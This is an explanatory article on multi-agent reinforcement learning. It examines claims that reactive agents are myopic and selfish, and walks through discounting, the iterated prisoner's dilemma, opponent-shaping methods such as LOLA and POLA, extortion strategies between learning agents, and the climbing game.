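# Reactive policies, short-sighted optimisation and local rationality in multi-agent reinforcement learning

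## What "reactive", "myopic" and "locally rational" mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its applications include teams of warehouse robots, board and video games, self-driving cars and automated trading. MARL combines two older fields, reinforcement learning and game theory. Its learning method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Game theory provides the concepts for situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what the others choose.

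Critics of MARL often say that its agents merely react to what they observe, that they optimise short-sightedly, and that each pursues its own reward, leaving the group worse off than it need be. One of these criticisms can be true of an agent while the others are false. Distinguishing them requires a little of the formal model.

### The stochastic game

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, and the observation is all or part of the state. A policy is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each available action.

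Learning means improving the policy, and that requires a yardstick. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook of the field, use the expected value of the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the present action, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still has about 37 per cent of its full weight. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the process stops after any given step. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95 and 2 at γ = 0.5. Albrecht and colleagues use the word "myopic" for an agent whose γ is close to 0. They also stress that γ is part of the learning objective, which the designer fixes when posing the problem.

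The stochastic game extends this picture to several agents. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Many MARL papers call it a Markov game and credit a paper of 1994 by the computer scientist Michael Littman, but the two names stand for one model, as UoE Agents' *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post from a research group in Edinburgh, points out. A stochastic game consists of:

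- a set of agents and a set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- for each agent, a set of actions;
- for each agent, a reward function, which turns the current state, everybody's actions and the next state into a number;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everybody's actions.

At each step, all agents act simultaneously, the state changes, and each agent receives its own reward. The game has the Markov property, meaning that once the current state and actions are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. Each agent i has its own return, Gᵢ, and the sum of these returns is the collective return, the usual measure of how well the group does. With only one agent, the stochastic game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning.

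### The criticism and the proposed remedy

*GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence* (Wang and Zhang, 2025), a position paper, argues that conventional methods typically map observations directly to actions, and that such mappings are "basic stimulus-response mechanisms". This reactive learning often suffers from "myopic optimization", in which agents pursue rewards without enough regard for long-term consequences or their effect on the wider system. Under a "local rationality assumption", each agent optimises for itself, but strategies that are optimal locally may be poor globally. The paper adds that these agents cannot anticipate future events and prepare for them.

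This passage relies on six cited works and reports no experiment of its own. Five of the works are surveys or overviews, and the sixth is the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, which Wang and Zhang cite for the claim about myopia. But in the textbook, as above, myopia means a low discount factor, which is a choice of objective and does not follow from mapping observations to actions.

As a remedy, Wang and Zhang propose building agents from generative models, the techniques behind modern text and image generators. Each agent would have a world model, a learned simulator that forecasts the environment several steps ahead and lets the agent try out courses of action without taking them. Its policy would generate whole sequences of actions, conditioned on predictions of what the other agents are about to do and how their policies will change. The agent would also forecast emergent behaviour,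 meaning group patterns that arise from the agents' interaction and that no single agent's policy contains, such as the lanes that form when two crowds walk through each other.

Wang and Zhang's paper sets out a research programme. Its milestones for the following one to two years include demonstrating that proactive agents do better than reactive ones in controlled environments. Evidence for either its diagnosis or its proposed remedy therefore has to come from elsewhere.

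### Four settings in one learning rule

The simplest way to train several agents shows how loosely the parts of the diagnosis hang together. In independent learning, each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Suppose the algorithm is Q-learning, one of the classics. Agent i then keeps a table of numbers Qᵢ(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

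Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes. To act, the agent looks up the current state and picks the action with the highest entry, though it sometimes picks a random action to explore.

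Four different properties sit in four different places in that line:

| Property | Where it sits in the rule | How a designer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the argument s | use the history of observations instead |
| Horizon | γ | raise or lower it |
| Allowance for others' learning | nowhere | add a model of how the others learn |
| Whose reward | rᵢ | put in the group's total |

A designer can change each of the four rows independently. But the criticism is based on the assumption that the first row determines the second and that the last is another effect of the same problem.

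### Why a reactive agent need not be myopic

A reactive policy, in the strict sense, picks an action from the current observation alone. Suppose an agent with such a policy can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 3. With discount factor γ, taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3γ, so the agent does better to wait whenever γ exceeds 1/3. Waiting is worth 2.7 at γ = 0.9 and 0.6 at γ = 0.2. In both cases the policy has the same form, a single rule that maps the offer to either "wait" or "take". It has no memory and makes no forecast when it chooses, so any weight it gives to future reward was set during training.

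Albrecht and colleagues give a slightly richer example, in which a Mars rover must return to its base. It can go straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or falling fatally (−10). Or it can take a longer route past two sites, where it gets −1 for each site it reaches, risks −3 if it gets stuck on the rocks, and gets +10 if it arrives at the base. With γ = 0.95, the long route is worth 4.1 and the slope 0, so the rover should take the long route. With γ = 0.5, the distant +10 is discounted to a quarter of its value and the long route is worth about −0.03, so the slope is slightly better. Neither rover has any memory, and they differ only in horizon.

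This holds for every finite Markov decision process in which the agent sees the full state: some memoryless policy achieves the highest expected return that any policy can, including policies that remember everything. The reason is the Markov property. If the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future once the present state is known, it adds nothing to the choice of action either. The best policy simply takes, in each state, the action with the highest true Q-value, and that value already counts all later rewards. (Where the agent sees only part of the state the guarantee lapses, since an earlier observation may contain something that the present one lacks.)

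Conversely, an agent can use the whole history of play but optimise only its next move. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning methods in game theory, an agent counts how often its opponent has played each move, then plays whatever would do best against those frequencies in the next round.

Published formulas are a poor guide to how often MARL agents are strictly reactive, because an agent that looks memoryless on paper may have a memory. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in their survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from the state to an action. Albrecht and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history, and they note that many papers write it as a function of the latest observation only for brevity. The neural network that implements the policy is often recurrent, which means it passes an internal summary of earlier observations from each step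 to the next.

Wang and Zhang may mean only that the agent does no planning when it makes a decision. That complaint would be fairer, because table entries learned in one environment can be wrong in another, where an agent with an accurate model could work out a new answer. But it does not apply to all of MARL. Albrecht and colleagues count AlphaZero as a MARL algorithm, and this Google DeepMind program searches through possible continuations before each move in chess or Go.

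A small experiment in the same textbook shows how much the simplest kind of agent can do. Two agents start in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid with two items near the centre. Either agent can collect the light item alone, for a reward of 1/3. To collect the heavy item, both agents must stand beside it and lift at the same time, for a reward of 1/3 each. Both agents see the whole grid, γ is 0.99, and each runs the independent Q-learning rule above on its own rewards. Over 50 training runs they converged on the fastest possible solution, which takes 13 steps. One agent walks straight to the heavy item and waits, while the other picks up the light item on its way to join its partner.

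So an agent with no memory, no model of its partner and no interest in its partner's reward takes up a position in advance and waits for help. A central learner that chose both agents' actions at once reached the same solution more slowly, because it had to explore 36 action combinations in each state, while each independent learner had only 6 actions to explore. This is a single toy task that is fully observable and in which the agents' interests hardly conflict, but it is enough to refute the idea that reactive agents cannot prepare for the future.

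### Allowing for the others' learning

What the foraging agents lack is any allowance for the fact that the partner is learning too. From the point of view of agent i, the other agents' policies are part of the machinery that produces the next state. Write T for the game's transition function and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except i. Agent i then faces the transition probabilities

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × (probability that the others choose a₋ᵢ in s)

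where the sum runs over all the combinations a₋ᵢ. If the others keep to fixed memoryless policies, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and some memoryless policy is again the best that agent i can have. If the others are learning, the second factor drifts. The table that agent i has built up then describes partners who no longer behave that way, and the proofs that Q-learning converges no longer apply.

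A naive learner improves its policy as if the other agents' policies were fixed. An agent can go beyond this in two ways, which are easy to confuse. It can model what the others currently do in order to predict their next move, or it can account for how its own behaviour changes what they later learn to do, which researchers call opponent shaping. An agent that predicts its partners very well can still ignore its own influence on them. Remembering the past and valuing future rewards are not enough for either step, since an agent with γ = 0.99 and a perfect record of the past can still treat its partners' policies as fixed.

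### Individually optimal, collectively worse

That leaves the question of whose reward the agent maximises. Huh and Mohapatra define a rational agent as one whose actions maximise its own expected return. Local rationality is this property in each member of a group, whatever the effect on the rest. The prisoner's dilemma isolates it. Two agents choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. In the traditional story they are suspects under separate questioning, to cooperate is to stay silent, and the rewards are years in prison with a minus sign. The first number in each cell belongs to the agent that picks the row:

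| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent's best response is a policy that maximises its expected return when the other agents' policies are fixed. If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. If the other agent defects, defecting yields −2 and cooperating yields −3. Defection is therefore the best response to either move.

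UoE Agents argue that "each agent maximises its own return" is an incomplete problem statement, because an agent's return depends on what the others do. Nobody can check whether a policy is optimal until the others' policies are specified. The usual solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are all best responses to one another, so that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both agents defect and each receives −2.

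Both agents would receive −1 if both cooperated. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. It raises the collective return from −4 to −2. Mutual defection is the only one of the four cells that allows a Pareto improvement, and it is the cell the agents reach when each plays its individually optimal policy. An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than it could be, because the definition requires only that each policy be a best reply to the others.

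The usual suspects are absent from this example. There is no earlier observation to forget and no later reward to discount, and nobody learns anything between moves, because there is only one move. Foresight would not help either. An agent with a flawless predictive model of its opponent would know which column it was in, and would defect in both. (Repeated play is another matter, since an agent can then make its next move depend on the other's last one.)

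Changing the reward does help. If each agent receives the sum of the two payoffs in the cell, each gets −2 when both cooperate, −3 when only one defects and −4 when both defect. Cooperation is then the best response to either move, even though the agents are as short-sighted and rational as before.

The proposed remedy, better world models, is relevant to memory, horizon and the prediction of others, but it is weakest on the fourth point, the agents' objectives. Wang and Zhang have each agent plan for "local objectives that contribute to overall system performance". This assumes that pursuing local objectives helps the whole system, which is false in the prisoner's dilemma.

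Local rationality is a fault in only some games. In a two-player game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the collective return is constant and there is no group interest to neglect. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so an agent that maximises its own return also maximises everyone else's. Much MARL research studies common-reward games, where the charge of selfishness does not apply, although the agents may still fail to find the best joint policy.

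### Four questions for any case

A poor result for the group, measured by the collective return against the best that was attainable, does not by itself show which property is to blame. Finding out means asking four things about the system:

1. What does the agent see and remember? It may act on the latest observation alone or on some record of earlier ones, and the observation may show the whole state or a part of it.
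2. How far ahead does it count reward? The discount factor answers this, together with the number of steps before the game ends.
3. Does it allow for the others' learning, or does it treat their policies as fixed?
4. Whose reward does it maximise: its own, the group's, or some mixture of the two?

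## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: agents that ignore each other's learning

When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, a move in one round can affect what the other agent does in the next. The payoffs within a round are unchanged, and γ can again be read as the probability that another round follows. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, 0, for defecting while the other cooperates), R (reward, −1, for mutual cooperation), P (punishment, −2, for mutual defection) and S (sucker, −3, for cooperating while the other defects).

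Under these payoffs, each agent starts a round at −2, gains 2 if the other agent cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Whether a self-interested agent should cooperate therefore depends on whether doing so leads the other agent to cooperate in return.

### What one remembered move makes possible

Suppose that neither agent can see any earlier move. Each policy is then a single number, the probability of cooperating. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, agent 1's expected reward per round is

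−2 + 2q − p

which is highest at p = 0, whatever q may be. Patience makes no difference, because summing over discounted rounds multiplies the whole expression by 1/(1 − γ) and leaves the best p where it was. One blind agent is enough to rule out cooperation. Its partner may have a perfect memory, but the partner cannot influence an agent that doesn't see its moves. The partner therefore does best to defect, and the blind agent's best reply to a defector is to defect as well. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

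Now suppose both agents see the pair of moves from the previous round. A policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such policy. It cooperates in the opening round and then repeats the other agent's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both.

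A harsher policy, grim trigger, cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. This permanent punishment gives the cleanest condition for cooperation. Against a grim-trigger opponent, an agent can cooperate throughout, or it can defect now and face defection from the next round on:

- cooperate throughout: R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)
- defect now: T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiply both by 1 − γ, and cooperation turns out to be at least as good when R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, which rearranges to

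γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For the payoffs here, the right-hand side is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2, so an even chance of another round is enough. Defecting for ever is the most severe punishment available to an opponent, so below this threshold no pair of policies that cooperates in every round is an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving but has the same threshold with these payoffs. A single defection gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperating is at least as good when 2γ ≥ 1.

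Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both strictly reactive if the observation includes the last joint action. Each is a lookup table with five entries. Grim trigger cooperates in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, and otherwise defects. The agent doesn't need to store anything, because the observation contains all the history it uses. Adding the last joint action to the input therefore allows full cooperation from the same kind of lookup rule that can only defect without it.

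None of this guarantees that agents will cooperate. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of lecture notes from Northwestern University, explains why agents that know the number of rounds in advance defect in all of them. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In the endless game, always defecting is still an equilibrium at every γ, since cooperating with an agent that never cooperates lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each round. Patient agents also have infinitely many other equilibria, and which one they reach depends on how they learn.

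### Two naive learners

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave two agents everything that cooperation requires on paper. Each agent had the five-entry policy, saw the last joint action, and maximised its own return with γ = 0.96, which corresponds to a game of 25 rounds on average. The naive learner's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters that set each agent's five probabilities, and V₁ is agent 1's expected return. The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which small changes to θ₁ raise that return fastest, and δ is the step size. The formula treats θ₂ as a constant, although agent 2 updates it in the same way at the same time.

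Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 that each gets from permanent mutual defection. They had enough memory to play tit-for-tat, and their discount factor γ was nearly twice the threshold at which tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation.

Suppose that agent 2 reacts only to agent 1's last move, and define its responsiveness, r₂, as its probability of cooperating after agent 1 cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after agent 1 defects. Tit-for-tat has a responsiveness of 1 and always defecting has 0. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers agent 1's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2r₂. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if 2γr₂ exceeds 1, which at γ = 0.96 means that r₂ must exceed about 0.52. Policies that start out random are rarely that responsive, which may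 explain why both agents usually learn to defect.

The calculation also gives the same result whatever agent 2 did last, so the naive update either raises agent 1's probability of cooperating after both of agent 2's possible moves or lowers it after both. The update does not reward agent 1 for responding differently to cooperation and defection, though agent 2 has a reason to cooperate only if agent 1's response depends on what agent 2 does.

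Some pairs of naive learners do learn to cooperate, however. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), which set out to explain collusion between pricing algorithms, proves that two ordinary Q-learners can move from always defecting to a cooperative policy called Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates after a round in which both agents made the same move and defects otherwise. The proof relies on self-play, in which the agent learns against itself. In simulations without that assumption, the learners switch between several policies but still mostly play Pavlov. Naive learners usually defect under gradient learning from random starting policies, but other learning rules can lead to different behaviour.

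### What LOLA adds

LOLA, the method that takes its name from the title of the paper by Foerster and colleagues, changes what the agent maximises. Agent 1 now looks at V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after agent 2 has taken one more naive learning step. That step is Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the step size that LOLA assumes for agent 2. It depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. A first-order approximation then gives the update

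θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Without its last term, this is the naive update. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each small change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change agent 2's next learning step. Their product shifts agent 1's policy in a direction that makes agent 2's learning step better for agent 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 benefits when agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2 has more reason to cooperate when agent 1 is more responsive. The extra term therefore pushes agent 1's responsiveness up, towards tit-for-tat.

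Pairs of LOLA agents ended with an average reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues report that the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat was 81.0 per cent for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for naive learning. The 20.8 per cent can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, since that would have raised their average reward to about −1.8. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, the averages were −1.17 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

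| Pair | Sees the last round | γ | Allows for the other's learning | Whose reward | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | any | no | own | −2 (equilibrium) |
| Naive | yes | 0.96 | no | own | −1.98 |
| LOLA | yes | 0.96 | one step | own | −1.06 |

The naive and LOLA pairs differ only in their learning rule. Agents in both pairs receive the same observations, discount future rewards equally, and maximise only their own reward. Most of the group's loss in this experiment therefore comes from the learning rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective of surprising results, reports that the researchers did not expect LOLA agents to rediscover tit-for-tat.

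Selfish agents also have a reason to adopt LOLA, because in a further set of runs it earned an agent more whether its partner was a naive learner or another LOLA agent. Two naive learners received −1.99 each. When one of them switched to LOLA, it received −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54. When both used LOLA, each received −1.04. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent it received −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA received.

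LOLA influences the other agent's learning rather than merely predicting it, and this difference matters. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, splits the full gradient into an "anticipate" term and a "shape" term. With only the "anticipate" term, an agent predicts the opponent's policy after its next step and responds to that. With the "shape" term, which Foerster and colleagues keep, an agent adjusts its own policy so that the opponent's next step goes in a useful direction. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, note that anticipation alone leads to unconditional defection, just as a perfect forecast does in the one-shot game.

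### LOLA's assumptions, and two repairs

LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner that will take one learning step of a known size, and that agent 1 has access to the opponent's payoffs and policy parameters. When two LOLA agents play each other, each is wrong about the other's learning rule. Needing the parameters is also a practical problem, because a real opponent is unlikely to reveal them.

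An agent can instead fit a model of the opponent to the moves it observes, but this led to less cooperation when Foerster and colleagues tested it in the Coin Game. In this game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin brings its collector 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and LOLA agents with fitted models did so about 60 per cent of the time.

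Zhao and colleagues found a less obvious weakness in LOLA, which is that the outcome of learning depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to parameterise the policy. A neural network can represent the same policy with many different sets of weights. LOLA takes its step in the space of weights, so two networks that behave identically before an update can behave quite differently after it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator pays 1 into a pot, the game multiplies the pot by a factor f between 1 and 2, and the two agents split it equally. With these payoffs, the formula above gives the condition γ ≥ 2/f − 1. The threshold is again 1/2 at f = 1.33 and approaches 1 as f falls towards 1, so cooperation is harder to sustain when f is low. With a five-entry table and well-chosen settings, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs at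 every f above 1. With a neural network, it failed at the lower values of f. When Zhao and colleagues kept the table but changed its coordinates in a way that still let the agents express every policy, LOLA never found tit-for-tat.

Their alternative, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β D(π₁, π₁′)

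where π₂′ is the policy that agent 2 would learn in response to π₁′, and D is the distance between the action probabilities of the old and new policies. The weight β sets how strongly the agent avoids large changes. No weights or table entries appear in the formula, so two networks with the same behaviour get the same update. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, and the practical versions approximate it with many small gradient steps.

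With this method, agents found tit-for-tat whether they used a table or a network, and mostly still did after the change of coordinates. Zhao and colleagues then used recurrent networks to let the agents condition on the entire history of play, and trained ten pairs with each method. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, and they defected against a program that always defects. LOLA agents with the same memory often learned to defect unconditionally, so a longer memory doesn't by itself make up for a poor learning rule. POLA's drawback is that it usually needs many more simulated games for each update.

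Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) criticise the one-step look-ahead in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They call methods that consider only a few of the opponent's updates "myopic". This short-sightedness differs from a low γ within the game, since an agent can count rewards 25 rounds ahead while considering only the opponent's next learning step.

Their method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per step in the long run:

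lim (1/T) (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T), as T grows without limit

Reward collected while the opponent is still learning has no weight in this limit, so only the behaviour the opponent eventually settles on matters. The agent infers the opponent's current policy, and how it changes, from the moves it observes.

The main tests of FURTHER do not include the prisoner's dilemma, but one uses Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two agents want to make the same choice but disagree on which. Kim and colleagues paired FURTHER with a Q-learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach and received nothing until the Q-learner's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. Both then chose Bach, and the FURTHER agent received 2 per round, its best outcome. Another method, LILI, also models the opponent's learning but maximises discounted reward, and it often settled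 on Stravinsky. LILI did worse than FURTHER at every discount factor γ tested, and its training became unstable as γ approached 1.

Taking a longer view of the opponent's learning can therefore help, but in this test the benefit went to the agent that took the longer view, because it led the other agent to the outcome that the first agent preferred.

Newer methods reduce what the agent must know. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which builds the shaping term into a standard training algorithm and works with more than two agents. However, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked each rival method against its published results before admitting it to a tournament, and Advantage Alignment failed the check.

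### When shaping turns into extortion

LOLA agents shape each other's learning for their own benefit, which need not benefit the group. Hutter gives a counterexample, the tandem game, in which two agents pick numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each agent wants its own number to be high and the other's to be low. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. A LOLA agent raises its number because it expects the other agent to learn to lower its own. When both do this with η = 0.1, Hutter's formula gives x + y ≈ 1.31 and a combined payoff of about −0.8. In the game of chicken, two agents that each try to make the other yield can crash, which is the worst result for both.

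The prisoner's dilemma has its own version of this behaviour, extortion, which the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation the other agent's best reply but keeps most of the gain. Suppose it cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the other agent cooperates, and never after the other agent defects. Its responsiveness is 0.6, above the 0.52 that a naive learner with γ = 0.96 needs, so the naive learner learns to cooperate in every round. The learner then receives −1.8 per round, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection. The extorter receives −0.6, better than it would get from mutual cooperation.

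Lee and colleagues observed something close to this with DUOS, an update rule they found by meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for the rule itself. DUOS uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. After it had played a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When the researchers replayed each run with DUOS playing its final policy, unchanged, from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. DUOS had therefore induced cooperation by the way it kept changing its policy. But two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating with each other in 99.8 per cent of rounds.

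Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation for why agents that exploit naive learners would cooperate with each other. They trained agents on sequences of many games, so that an agent could watch its opponent learn from one game to the next. Against naive learners, these learning-aware agents became extorters, even if they started out always defecting. When two extorters then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

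The 60 per cent extorter shows how this can happen. Two of them do badly at first, because each sometimes fails to return cooperation and neither forgives, so both end up defecting. But each faces a partner that returns 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 = 1.15 on average for every 1 it gives up by cooperating. Cooperating more therefore raises its own payoff, and learning moves each agent in that direction.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained only against each other could not escape mutual defection. None of their opponents visibly learned from one game to the next, so training gave the agents no evidence that their behaviour could change another agent's policy. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents did reach cooperation. Playing against naive learners moved the learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against each other then moved them from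 extortion to cooperation.

The same account explains why LOLA's results depend on how many learning steps it looks ahead. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. After a step or two, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to extort, so the agent learns to cooperate with an extorter. After twenty steps, the simulated opponent has become easy to shape and no longer resembles the real one. Both agents then try to extort each other and fail. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against one of these twenty-step policies, the policy did extort it.

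This complicates Kim and colleagues' case for looking further ahead. FURTHER benefited from a long look-ahead against a Q-learner that really was naive, but when both agents tried to shape each other's learning, a longer look-ahead based on a wrong model of the opponent led to worse results.

### Ordinary learners with varied opponents

Most of these methods build shaping into the learning rule or divide the agents into fast, naive learners and slow ones that watch them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), which Meulemans co-authored, uses neither approach and tests whether the same mechanism can arise from standard training.

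Their agents play games of 100 rounds with payoffs 2 higher than those above, so mutual cooperation brings 1 per round and mutual defection 0. This shift leaves the threshold for γ at 1/2. In theory, cooperation in a game of known length should unravel from the end, but Weis and colleagues judge that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game were endless. Each agent has a recurrent network that processes the full history of the current game. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with a fixed policy of the five-entry kind, with all five probabilities drawn at random. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it is facing.

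Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard independent learning method with no model of the other agent. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the next observation, reward and action. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate possible continuations for 15 rounds, then shifts its choice towards the move with the better simulated return.

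Across ten random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. In one variant, the agents trained only against another learning agent, without the random opponents. In the other, the random opponents stayed, but at the start of each game the agent received either its opponent's exact probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learning agent. In both variants, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

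To find out why the mixture works, Weis and colleagues trained PPI agents in three separate steps:

1. They trained an agent against random fixed opponents only. It learned to identify its opponent from the first moves of a game and to switch to the best reply before the game was over. This is learning "in context": the agent's behaviour adapts during the game while the weights of its network stay the same.
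2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. An opponent that adapts to whatever it meets will adapt to an extorter as well, by cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They took two extorters and trained them against each other. Within a game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more. The updates to the weights then reinforced this from game to game, and both agents ended up cooperative.

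In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The random opponents keep the agents adaptive, which makes them open to extortion by other learning agents, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. This account also fits the failure of the agents that knew their opponents in advance. They didn't need to work out during the game whom they were playing, so they had less reason to become adaptive, which extortion requires.

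The evidence for the third step is weaker with A2C. When Weis and colleagues repeated the sequence with that algorithm on five seeds, the pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes fell back into defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. They also suggest that language models, which learn in context and train on varied data, might come to cooperate in a similar way. The experiment covers only small networks in a two-player game with two actions.

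In terms of the four questions, these agents remember the whole game, give substantial weight to rewards many rounds ahead (γ is 0.99 for A2C) and maximise their own reward. They are naive learners in the sense that their learning rule doesn't account for changes in the other agent's weights. But much of the other agent's adaptation now happens within the game, where it affects rewards in later rounds that are already included in the return.

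Wang and Zhang propose to cure short-sightedness with generative world models. PPI has the main parts of this remedy, since it predicts the other agent's moves with a learned model and tries out courses of action in simulation. When trained without the random opponents, it defected just as A2C did. The lack of these opponents may not fully explain the result, because Weis and colleagues also changed the games on which the predictor first trained. Normally these were games between random five-entry policies, which react to the last round. In the variant they consisted of purely random moves, from which a predictor can only learn that opponents do not react. Planning with an accurate model of such opponents leads to defection.

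The variant with known opponents doesn't have this problem, because the random opponents remained in the pool. The planning agents still ended in mutual defection, even though they knew more about whom they were facing than the agents that cooperated did.

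## The climbing game: a shared goal and a poor outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can gain at the other's expense, so it is not very surprising that the pair does badly. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) removed that conflict by having pairs of Q-learners play games in which both agents always receive the same payoff. The learners still often settled for less than the best outcome. One of these games, the climbing game, is still used as a test, for instance in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) and *QSIM* (2026).

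Each agent picks one of three actions, A, B or C, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents want the 11, and a single controller that chose both actions would find it by trying all nine combinations. But the agents don't know the table and have to learn from the payoffs they receive. An independent learner also doesn't observe its partner's actions, so its estimate for each of its own actions is an average over whatever the partner was doing at the time.

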